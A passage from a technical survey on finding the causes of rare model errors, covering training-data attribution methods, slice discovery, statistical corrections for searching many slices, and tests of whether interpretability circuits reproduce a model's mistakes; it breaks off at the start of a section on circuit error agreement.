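### Making it work for large models

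GPT-2 small has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. K-FAC, an approximation from 2015, treats each layer separately and estimates the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For an MLP weight matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, K-FAC stores about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion. EK-FAC also corrects K-FAC's estimate of the amount of curvature in each direction.

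Grosse and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters, using EK-FAC. They compared their estimates with a measure of how the finished model would respond to a change in one example's weight if it had to stay close to its current state. They didn't check the estimates by retraining, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that practical influence estimates can track this measure even when they disagree with retraining.

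Two other methods simplify the calculation further. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), drops the Hessian and adds up how closely the two gradients align at several points during training. TRAK, from 2023, compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection and averages the results over several trained models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It works backward through the whole training run, calculating at each step how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected the final output. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, which is rare for neural networks. But it requires the original data, the data order, the model's starting weights, and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

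For one prediction, this takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. That could be reasonable for a single important error in a small or fine-tuned model, but each further prediction adds to the total. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by tracing weighted combinations of predictions and using the results to estimate the influences on each prediction. Someone investigating many errors could also use influence scores to group them, as Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) do in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*.

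### Checking estimates by retraining

The standard way to check an attribution method is to remove a random share of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the new loss on a test input with the loss the method predicted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses over many random subsets is called the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. TRAK and EK-FAC scored at most about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

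These results show that exact influence can predict the combined effect of removing many random examples. But to explain an error, we need to know whether removing a few chosen examples changes the answer. Yang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, for which the approximation works well. They looked for the smallest set of training examples that would flip each prediction, then removed that set and retrained the model. The classifiers in this table took their inputs from BERT.

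| Task | Predictions for which the method found a set | Predictions that flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 79% | 72% |
| Emotion in text | 83% | 71% |
| Tweet sentiment | 90% | 68% |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% |

When the method found a set, removing it usually worked. But the sets averaged between 135 and 569 examples, so a case like the movie review, where a single example was responsible, is unusual.

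For language models, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that part of the problem was the way methods score a document. With $p$ for the probability the model gives to the next token, the gradients of the usual loss and of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

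A token the model has learned to predict confidently contributes almost nothing to the usual score, even if it states the fact we are tracing. In one test with invented facts, switching to log-odds moved a document that taught the relevant fact from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents for a set of factual questions and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 40% when TRAK used log-odds, up from 8%. Removing EK-FAC's choices lowered accuracy by 46%, up from 30%, when EK-FAC used log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. These experiments traced correct answers, but the same problem would hide a document that taught the model something false.

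### A repair that worked and two that failed

Ladhak and colleagues traced specific errors made by BART, a language model that they had trained to summarize New York Times articles. In 18.05% of cases, its summaries named people who didn't appear in the article. They took 20 of these summaries and corrected them by hand, then searched for the cause as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model briefly on the corrected summaries and another copy on the wrong ones.
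2. Score each training example by how much higher its loss is in the copy trained on the corrected summaries.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank all the training data.
4. Remove the examples most likely to be bad and retrain.

Removing 50,000 examples lowered the rate of invented names to 5.24%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn left the rate almost unchanged, at 17.86%, so removing that many examples doesn't reduce the errors by itself. After the repair, the summaries matched the reference summaries slightly less well.

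Comparing wrong outputs with corrected ones was essential. In a separate test, Ladhak and colleagues replaced "London" with "Belfast" in some training summaries and tried to find the altered examples. Without the classifier, their method scored 86 out of 100 for how well it ranked those examples. When they also removed the comparison, it scored 18. An example can make the wrong answer more likely just by training the model to write about the subject, but then it probably makes the right answer more likely too.

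This model's summaries often contained invented names, partly because many of its training summaries were flawed. Ladhak and colleagues warn that the method may be less useful when the data are clean and the model has learned a misleading pattern from correct examples. A rare error on an easy task could well arise this way.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples made four language models more or less likely to decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behavior much more, and it also had a larger effect than rewriting responses in randomly chosen examples. So rewriting an example can help correct an error even if the original version didn't cause it.

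### Effects smaller than the variation between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data, with different starting weights or a different data order, gives two different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error in predicting a retrained model's output into bias and variance across training runs, rather than across repeated runs of one input. A better prediction method can reduce the bias, but the variance comes from randomness in training, so the choice of data doesn't explain it.

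Variation between training runs can easily hide one example's effect. Suppose the margin on one prompt varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing an example raises the average margin by 0.02. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 5,000 training runs with the example and 5,000 without it. Estimates of an example's influence can vary too. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

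MAGIC avoids this by fixing all the randomness, so its answer applies to one particular model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how the data change the distribution of outputs across training runs. For instance, a training example might raise the share of runs that produce a rare error from 2% to 10%. If a copy of the model trained with a different random seed exists, it is worth checking for the same error. If the copy doesn't make the error, the data alone didn't determine the outcome.

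### Examples that rank high for everything

Influence scores multiply two gradients, so a training example with a very large gradient can score high for almost any test input. Mislabeled and atypical examples often have large gradients because the model fits them poorly. Koh and Liang used this to find mislabeled examples, ranking each training example by its influence on itself. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, notes that this ranking can't distinguish mislabeled examples from rare but useful ones.

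*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) found that when TracIn used only a model's last layer, the top-ranked training examples were unrelated to the test input and often the same for different inputs. Such a ranking is a problem for anyone explaining one error. A simple control is to rank the training examples in the same way for similar inputs that the model gets right, and ignore any example that ranks high for both the error and the correct cases.

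Another remedy is to scale all gradients to the same length, but this can favor short fragments. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used this scaling in *Under the Influence* to trace facts in GPT-2-type models. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences behind certain facts, then tested whether three influence methods could find those sentences. At most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. In some other tests, including Ladhak and colleagues' search for invented summaries, keyword search did better than the influence method TracIn. Keyword search also takes far less computation, so it is a sensible place to start.

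An error can also have a cause that neither method would suggest. One of Sindlinger and colleagues' models failed to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. A second model, trained without the sentences from which the first had learned many facts, including facts about Warsaw, answered correctly. The researchers think Warsaw had been a strong competing answer for several countries in the first model.

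### Missing data and the long tail

Every influence method ranks examples that are in the training data, so none can find the cause of an error when the cause is a missing example. Sindlinger and colleagues tested 7,731 facts. In one of their training sets, the two parts of a fact appeared together at least ten times for only 601 of them. The model got 18.8% of those 601 facts right, compared with 3.6% of all the facts. For most of its errors, the most likely explanation is that it had seen too little relevant text.

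Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why some errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of input make up a large share of the data. A model may see only one example of a rare kind and have no way to tell whether its label is right. Memorizing the label does little harm if the example is a one-off mistake, and it helps if more inputs of that kind appear later. Feldman showed that on such datasets a model must memorize labels to get close to the lowest possible error rate.

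He defines memorization by the same counterfactual as error tracing. For a training set $S$ that contains the example $(x_i,y_i)$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The value is close to 1 if the model almost always gives the label after seeing the example and almost never gives it otherwise.

By this argument, rare errors can come from a memorized bad label or from a gap in the data. Suppose 1% of a task's inputs belong to rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in $n$, and the training set has $n$ examples. About 37% of these kinds will be missing from the training set, and another 37% will appear exactly once. If the model is wrong on half of the missing kinds, those errors affect 0.18% of all inputs. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model memorizes them, errors on the kinds that appeared once affect another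 0.018%. Under these assumptions, gaps cause ten times as many errors as bad labels, but an influence ranking can find only the bad labels.

Feldman's result concerns classification, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Models can also get unseen inputs right by combining things they learned separately, which would make gaps in the training data less harmful. To test whether a gap caused a particular error, we can retrain with additional correct examples of the same kind, leaving out the failing input itself. As a control, we should do a separate retraining with an equal number of unrelated examples and see whether they repair the error as often.

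## Grouping errors that may share a cause

To retrain a model on more examples of the same kind as a failing input, we need to know what kind of input it is, and we can rarely tell from a single error. With a few dozen errors, we can look for a property that many of them share and check whether the model errs unusually often on inputs that have it. Researchers call such a group of inputs a slice, and they call the search for these groups slice discovery.

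Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. Let $S=1$ for inputs in a slice and $S=0$ for all others. With accuracy as the measure, the model underperforms on the slice if

$$\Pr[\text{correct}\mid S=1]<\Pr[\text{correct}\mid S=0]-\epsilon$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 10 percentage points, which is a high threshold for rare errors. If a model errs on 1% of other inputs, a slice with a 5% error rate wouldn't count, even though that rate is five times as high. A ratio of error rates may be more useful.

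A slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property that a person who knows the subject would recognize. Without this requirement, the set of all errors would be an ideal slice, because the model's accuracy on it is zero, even though it would explain nothing.

### Clustering first or tagging first

Most slice discovery methods were developed for image classifiers. Domino, an influential early one, clusters the inputs and then describes each cluster:

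1. **Embed.** CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the images into clusters. Each cluster $j$ has its own typical embeddings $z$, correct labels $y$ and predictions $\hat y$.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose own embedding fits the result best.

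In step 2, the fit between an image and cluster $j$ is

$$P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,P(y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, only the content of the images matters. Raising it favors clusters in which the model makes the same mistake.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weakness. They made one subclass rare in training, added a misleading correlation, or gave some examples wrong labels. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On image classifiers with a misleading correlation, simply sorting inputs by their correct and predicted labels worked better than Domino's clustering. This sorting takes minutes, so it is a good place to start.

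*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) tags images before looking for groups of errors. A GPT model proposes attributes such as object color and background clutter, lists possible tags for each one, and tags every image, including those the classifier got right. HiBug2 then searches combinations of tags, adding one tag at a time. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, the search can skip any longer combination that includes it. HiBug2 reports combinations on which accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the classifier's average, and removes any whose accuracy is higher than that of a broader combination covering the same images.

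On five classes of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for one classifier, 499 for another and 384 for a third. One slice contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the first classifier confused with polar bears.

Many of these slices overlap, so the model has fewer than a thousand separate faults. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the first classifier on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. It also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of its two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that shared neither. The overlapping slices may share a weakness, but their gain was small, and the experiment didn't include fine-tuning on 20 unrelated images for comparison.

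### Grouping by concepts or written explanations

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors of a concept bottleneck model, a type of model that makes errors easier to explain. The model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then uses only those predictions to choose a label. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers on the inputs it gets wrong, then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it.

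Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak groups. When they trained both stages of the model together, 83% to 100% of the ten most typical members of the matching slices belonged to the known group, compared with 50% to 86% for the best competing method on each dataset.

The errors in the slices had two kinds of cause. In some slices, the model predicted a concept incorrectly. For example, it misclassified some land birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. In others, it predicted every concept correctly, but the combination was rare in the training data. One model was trained to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of its training images of a 1 beside a 1 were red. When images of this pair weren't red, the model identified both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum. An ordinary language model has no such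 list of concepts, so CB-SLICE can't be applied to it directly.

Researchers studying language models often have another one explain each failure, then group the explanations. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) converts descriptions of failed conversations between AI agents into embeddings, sorts them into 16 clusters, and has a model name each cluster. The naming instructions rule out vague labels such as "verification", which could cover several problems.

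The number of groups depends heavily on the method. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 errors by AI meeting assistants into eight categories. The largest, overconfident paraphrases of ambiguous wording, contains 27% of the errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026) produces 536 descriptions for 1,244 failures by AI agents. On a subset of 961 failures, a fixed category for incomplete work contained 264, which ProbeAgent spread across 163 groups. Its largest group had 11 failures.

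Grouping failures alone also gives no error rate, so we need to count how often the property they share occurs among the successes. If 27% of a meeting assistant's errors involve ambiguous wording, but so do 27% of the passages it summarizes correctly, ambiguity made no difference to the error rate.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups 2,664 test questions by which of 18 models get them wrong. This approach uses other models' results to predict whether a model will fail, with an AUC of 0.88. However, if most models get a question wrong, another model probably will too, either because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. The high AUC therefore doesn't show that the failures in a group have the same cause.

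### Wrong for the same reason

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang and colleagues argue that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason", and they define the reason in terms of training data. For each test input $z$, their method, InfEmbed, lists the estimated influence $I(z'_i,z)$ of all $N$ training examples on the model's loss:

$$E(z)=\big(I(z'_1,z),\,\ldots,\,I(z'_N,z)\big)$$

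Two errors count as having the same reason if their lists of training-example influences are similar. Comparing these long lists is impractical, so InfEmbed gives each example a much shorter list $\mu$, usually of 100 numbers, chosen so that the estimated influence $I(z',z)$ equals $\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$. If two test inputs have nearly the same $\mu$, every training example has nearly the same estimated influence on both. InfEmbed clusters the test inputs by $\mu$.

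Grouping errors by the training examples that caused them is, in principle, different from grouping inputs that look alike. Two museum questions that differ only in a visitor's name could fail because of different training examples, while two unrelated questions could fail because of the same ones. In one of InfEmbed's slices, an image classifier got both vine snakes and analog clocks wrong. The training images that InfEmbed rated most harmful to the slice all contained a clock hand, which can look like a thin snake.

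In practice, the difference can be smaller. Wang and colleagues show that if we consider only a linear last layer and ignore the Hessian, the similarity between two inputs is

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')=\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,(x\cdot x')$$

Here $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0s for the others, $p$ is the model's list of probabilities, and $x$ is the activity entering the last layer. The bracket is large when the model mistakes the same correct answer for the same wrong one on both inputs, and $x\cdot x'$ is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly. This version therefore groups errors that meet both conditions, much as Domino does with CLIP's embeddings. Including more layers can add information that this formula leaves out.

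Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the same planted weaknesses. The table shows the share of each slice's top ten members that belonged to the planted group.

| Type of data | Method | Rare subclass | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
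| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain-wave recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

This is some evidence that InfEmbed can find errors with a shared cause, because the researchers who built these tests knew why the models failed. But the members of a planted group also tend to look alike, so the tests don't show whether InfEmbed was detecting the shared cause or the similar appearance.

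The other evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed's slices are more coherent than Domino's, but they measure coherence by the same quantity that InfEmbed's clustering tries to optimize. In the example with the snakes and clocks, they searched for harmful images in the test set instead of the training set, so the images they found couldn't have caused the errors, although similar training images might have.

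Another experiment with InfEmbed added a tag, stripe or blur to every training X-ray from one age group. About 80% of the examples that InfEmbed rated as contributing most to the resulting errors came from that group. Since every training X-ray in the group had the mark, this result can't separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the age group.

A direct test would be to remove the training examples to which InfEmbed attributes one slice's errors and retrain the model. If the errors share that cause, most of them should disappear, while errors in other slices should mostly remain. Wang and colleagues didn't report such a test. It would be especially valuable because approximate influence scores have often been poor predictors of retraining results.

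InfEmbed can still help identify what to investigate. A BERT model that sorted news stories into four topics made 475 errors, and nine slices contained 438 of them. One slice had 45 business stories that the model had classified as "world", including stories about Shell in Nigeria and cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that country names caused these errors. Another slice had 139 stories, mostly about technology companies, whose labels may have been wrong.

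The model misclassified all 45 business stories, but it may still be right about other business stories that name a country. When a model is confident and correct, $y-p$ is close to zero, so the example's influence embedding is usually close to zero too. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate correct answers from errors, even when the stories are otherwise similar.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

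Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people understand a model's weaknesses. They trained an image model to detect objects, then used Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, to find slices in which the model missed an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a control, they made "slices" from randomly chosen errors. Each method produced 20 slices.

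Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 images and described a group of images they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. This produced 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of all images with that object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

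| Source of the slice | Hypotheses that were correct | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The true success rates may be lower, because the matching images came from the same test set the algorithms had searched and could have included images from the original slices.

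A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. People also interpreted the same images differently. Of the slices that three people saw, all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25%, and all three disagreed for 30%.

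Johnson and colleagues think the main problem is that the algorithms look for groups with many errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that mention the first Monday, Tuesday or other weekday of a month, and a model gets 20 of them wrong. An algorithm might return a slice made up of those 20 questions and five similar ones that the model got right. Accuracy on this slice is 20%, and a reader would notice that every question in it contains "first". But accuracy on all 1,000 questions is 98%. The slice is coherent but isn't a representative sample of questions containing "first".

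The real cause may be narrower, such as "first" combined with a museum that closes on Mondays, or the 20 errors may have nothing else in common. Similarly, land birds photographed on water were a known weak group for Konforti and colleagues' bird classifier, but it still classified about 80% of them correctly.

### Slices that look bad by chance

Even a slice that includes every matching input in the test set can have a high error rate by luck. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs, and a slice of 40 inputs contains 4 errors. If membership in the slice makes no difference, the probability of at least 4 errors is

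$$\sum_{k=4}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{40-k}\approx0.0007$$

That would be strong evidence if we had chosen the slice before looking at the results. But if we searched 2,000 slices of this size, we would expect about $2{,}000\times0.0007=1.4$ of them to look at least this bad by chance. A search could easily cover more slices than that, since ten attributes with five possible tags each produce 16,175 combinations of up to three tags.

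Small slices cause the same problem when errors are common. A model with 78% accuracy would score at least 20 points below its average on about 5% of random groups of ten images. Some of the smallest slices that HiBug2 reports could therefore be due to chance.

The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of slices searched. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% across 2,000 slices, a slice should be flagged only if the probability of getting at least that many errors by chance is below 0.000025. A slice of 40 would then need 6 errors to be flagged, so this correction would often miss a slice of that size with a true error rate of 10%. SliceFinder, an older method, applies alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a limited false-positive allowance and each discovery adds to it.

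These corrections require knowing which slices we considered. If someone reads the errors until a pattern stands out, we can't count how many other patterns that person would have noticed. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore recommends using known errors to propose explanations, then testing those explanations in a separate step.

The best way to do this is to write down the description, collect new inputs that fit it, and leave the original 40 out of the new count. Suppose we decide in advance that 4 or more errors in 100 new inputs will count as confirmation. We will see that many errors about 1.8% of the time if the slice's true error rate is 1%, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10%.

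The slice's error rate on new inputs will probably be lower than the original rate, because we chose the slice for its high error rate. If the true rate is 3%, a test with 100 inputs has only about a 35% chance of finding 4 or more errors, so a failed test doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

More members of a group can be found in existing data. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, have a language model read each text and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is related to Muslims. This can find relevant texts that a keyword search would miss. Across 26 groups with known members, the method identified all seven on which another model did significantly worse, with one false positive. It was less accurate for rare groups. In a dataset where each group made up less than 3% of the texts, the best version had an average F1 score of only 59%. This score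 falls when members are missed or other texts are wrongly included. Someone testing a rare group should therefore check its members by hand.

If the data contain too few examples, we can generate more. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image generators. It requests 25 images of each concept, such as a jumping dog, and flags the concept if the success rate is below 80%. This flagged over 247,000 concepts for one model. If we treat each image as a pass or fail, a concept with a true success rate of 90% would be flagged about 3% of the time, so it is still worth testing flagged concepts with a second batch.

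Generated inputs can also be unusually hard or oddly worded. To check for this, we should generate a comparison set in the same way but without the suspected property. If the model does equally badly on both sets, the property isn't the cause.

### Errors that fit no group

Whether an error gets grouped with others depends partly on the method. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) prompts a language model to assign every record of an agent's work to exactly one category and to prefer fewer categories. Every failure then gets a group, even if it has little in common with the others. InfEmbed and other clustering methods may also put an error in a group where it doesn't belong.

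When an error can't be grouped with any others, the most common reason may be that the test set is too small. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a task's inputs and the model gets 20% of them wrong. A test of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten from the group and two errors, too few to stand out in a large search. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that statistical analysis may miss kinds of failure that are underrepresented in the test data. The relevant property may also be missing from the tags or embeddings. For example, grouping questions by topic probably wouldn't reveal that a model fails when the answer is prime.

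We can learn more about an error that fits no group by writing 100 new inputs that keep whatever seems distinctive about the failing one. If the model gets 15 of them wrong, the error is systematic, even though it was the only example in the original test. If the model gets all 100 right, the rule of three puts the error rate on inputs of that kind below about 3%. The error could still belong to a group defined by some other property, or to one where errors are only slightly more common than usual.

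## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors

An error that fits no group may still come from a mechanism researchers have already described. If someone has published a circuit for the task, we can run it on the failing input, with the rest of the model ablated, and see whether it gives the same wrong answer. If it gives the right answer, the circuit is missing something that contributed to the error. The usual circuit tests don't include this check.

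### How researchers usually validate a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for IOI in three ways. For faithfulness, they compared its average margin with GPT-2 small's. The model's was 3.56, and the circuit kept 87% of it, a gap of 0.46. For completeness, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked that the two average margins stayed close. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09. For minimality, they confirmed that every head in the circuit could change the average margin by at least 1% of its original value.

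All three tests average over prompts that the model almost always gets right. Comparing two averages can also hide disagreements that cancel out. If a circuit's margin is 2 higher than the model's on half of the prompts and 2 lower on the other half, the two averages are equal.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids the cancellation by measuring the distance between circuit and model on each example before averaging. But rare errors still have little effect on the average. If a circuit differs from the model ten times as much on the model's errors as on other prompts, the errors raise the average distance by only about 8% at an error rate of 0.88%.

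Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated faithfulness separately for each IOI prompt by dividing the circuit's margin by the model's. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

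The extreme scores probably come from near ties. If the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The score is also hard to interpret when the model makes an error. The model's margin is then negative, so a circuit that gives the right name scores below zero, and one that exaggerates the error scores above 100%.

Finding a separate circuit for each input doesn't solve the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tried this and still found large differences between inputs. In one example, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding connections raised it to around 80.

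Some studies leave out errors. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) filters its IOI prompts to those the model answers correctly, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits only on prompts that the model gets right. The second study found that IOI circuits differ by prompt format, but its data can't show whether they also differ between right and wrong answers.

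Even without filtering, a typical test set may be too small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses 200 prompts for each version of a task. On its sequence-completion tasks, the choice of prompts alone could shift a circuit's faithfulness by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points. A random set of 200 IOI prompts would contain fewer than two of GPT-2 small's errors on average, and 17% of such sets would contain none.

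### Looking for the worst disagreements

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, because averages hide these cases. The paper tests the IOI circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation ("docstring"), and a circuit for "greater-than", in which GPT-2 small must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

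They ran each circuit on an input $x$ and replaced the activity outside it with activity from another input $\tilde x$. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities $p_M$ and the circuit's probabilities $p_C$ over all possible next tokens $k$:

$$D(x,\tilde x)=\sum_k p_M(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(k\mid x)}{p_C(k\mid x,\tilde x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is nearly certain of a token, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 150, and a divergence of 14 means about 1 in a million.

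The test for each task paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs. In a milder test, the two inputs in a pair had to match in most details. For IOI, the matched inputs had the same place and object but different names.

| Replacement input | Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
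| | Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| | Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Matched | IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| | Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| | Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Matching greatly reduced the average IOI divergence, but the largest was still 15 times the average. The greater-than circuit was the most reliable. Its top answer was the same as the model's even in its ten worst cases in the first test.

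The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a "kiss" or a "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This could be part of the explanation, but four of the ten worst cases in the first test involved a basketball. The dataset has only eight objects, so there is little chance to test the idea on other romantic ones.

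On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement input, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word didn't appear in the input it was completing, so in those cases the wrong answer came from the replacement activity.

These tests measure disagreement between the circuit and the model, which can occur even when the model is correct. GPT-2 small gave the right name in all ten of the worst IOI cases from each test. In the matched cases, the circuit instead chose the name of the person giving the object.

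A circuit can also miss a model's error without a large divergence. Suppose the model gives the wrong name a probability of 45% and the right name 40%, while the circuit gives them 5% and 80%. If the model and circuit give every other token the same probability, the divergence is 0.71. This is ordinary for the IOI circuit, whose divergence was above 0.80 on a quarter of the matched pairs.

### How many samples a worst-case test needs

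Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples it takes to put an upper limit on a high percentile. To bound the 99th percentile, we can draw $n$ independent pairs, sort their divergences, and use the value at the 99.5th percentile of the sample. The extra 0.5 points are a safety allowance. With 1,049 pairs, this value is the sixth highest. It is a valid upper limit if at least six of the pairs come from the true top 1%, and the probability of that is

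$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(1049,\,0.01)\ge 6]\approx 0.95$$

For 95% confidence, 1,049 samples are enough. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and an allowance of 0.05 points takes 31,236 samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count the million pairs in the main test as 1,000 samples, because the pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements.

A limit on the 99th percentile does not constrain the worst 1% of cases. GPT-2 small errs on only 0.88% of IOI prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of those errors and still pass a strict test at the 99th percentile.

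*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's for every input within a small distance of some chosen examples. If the outputs are logits, the circuit's margin can differ from the model's by at most $2\delta$. On an error with a margin of −0.6, a tolerance below 0.3 would guarantee that the circuit also errs. The guarantee doesn't cover errors on inputs farther from the chosen examples.

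### Correct agreement and error agreement

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether circuits reproduce errors. With $\hat y_M$ for the model's choice among the candidate answers, $\hat y_C$ for the circuit's choice and $y$ for the correct answer, they measure correct agreement and error agreement:

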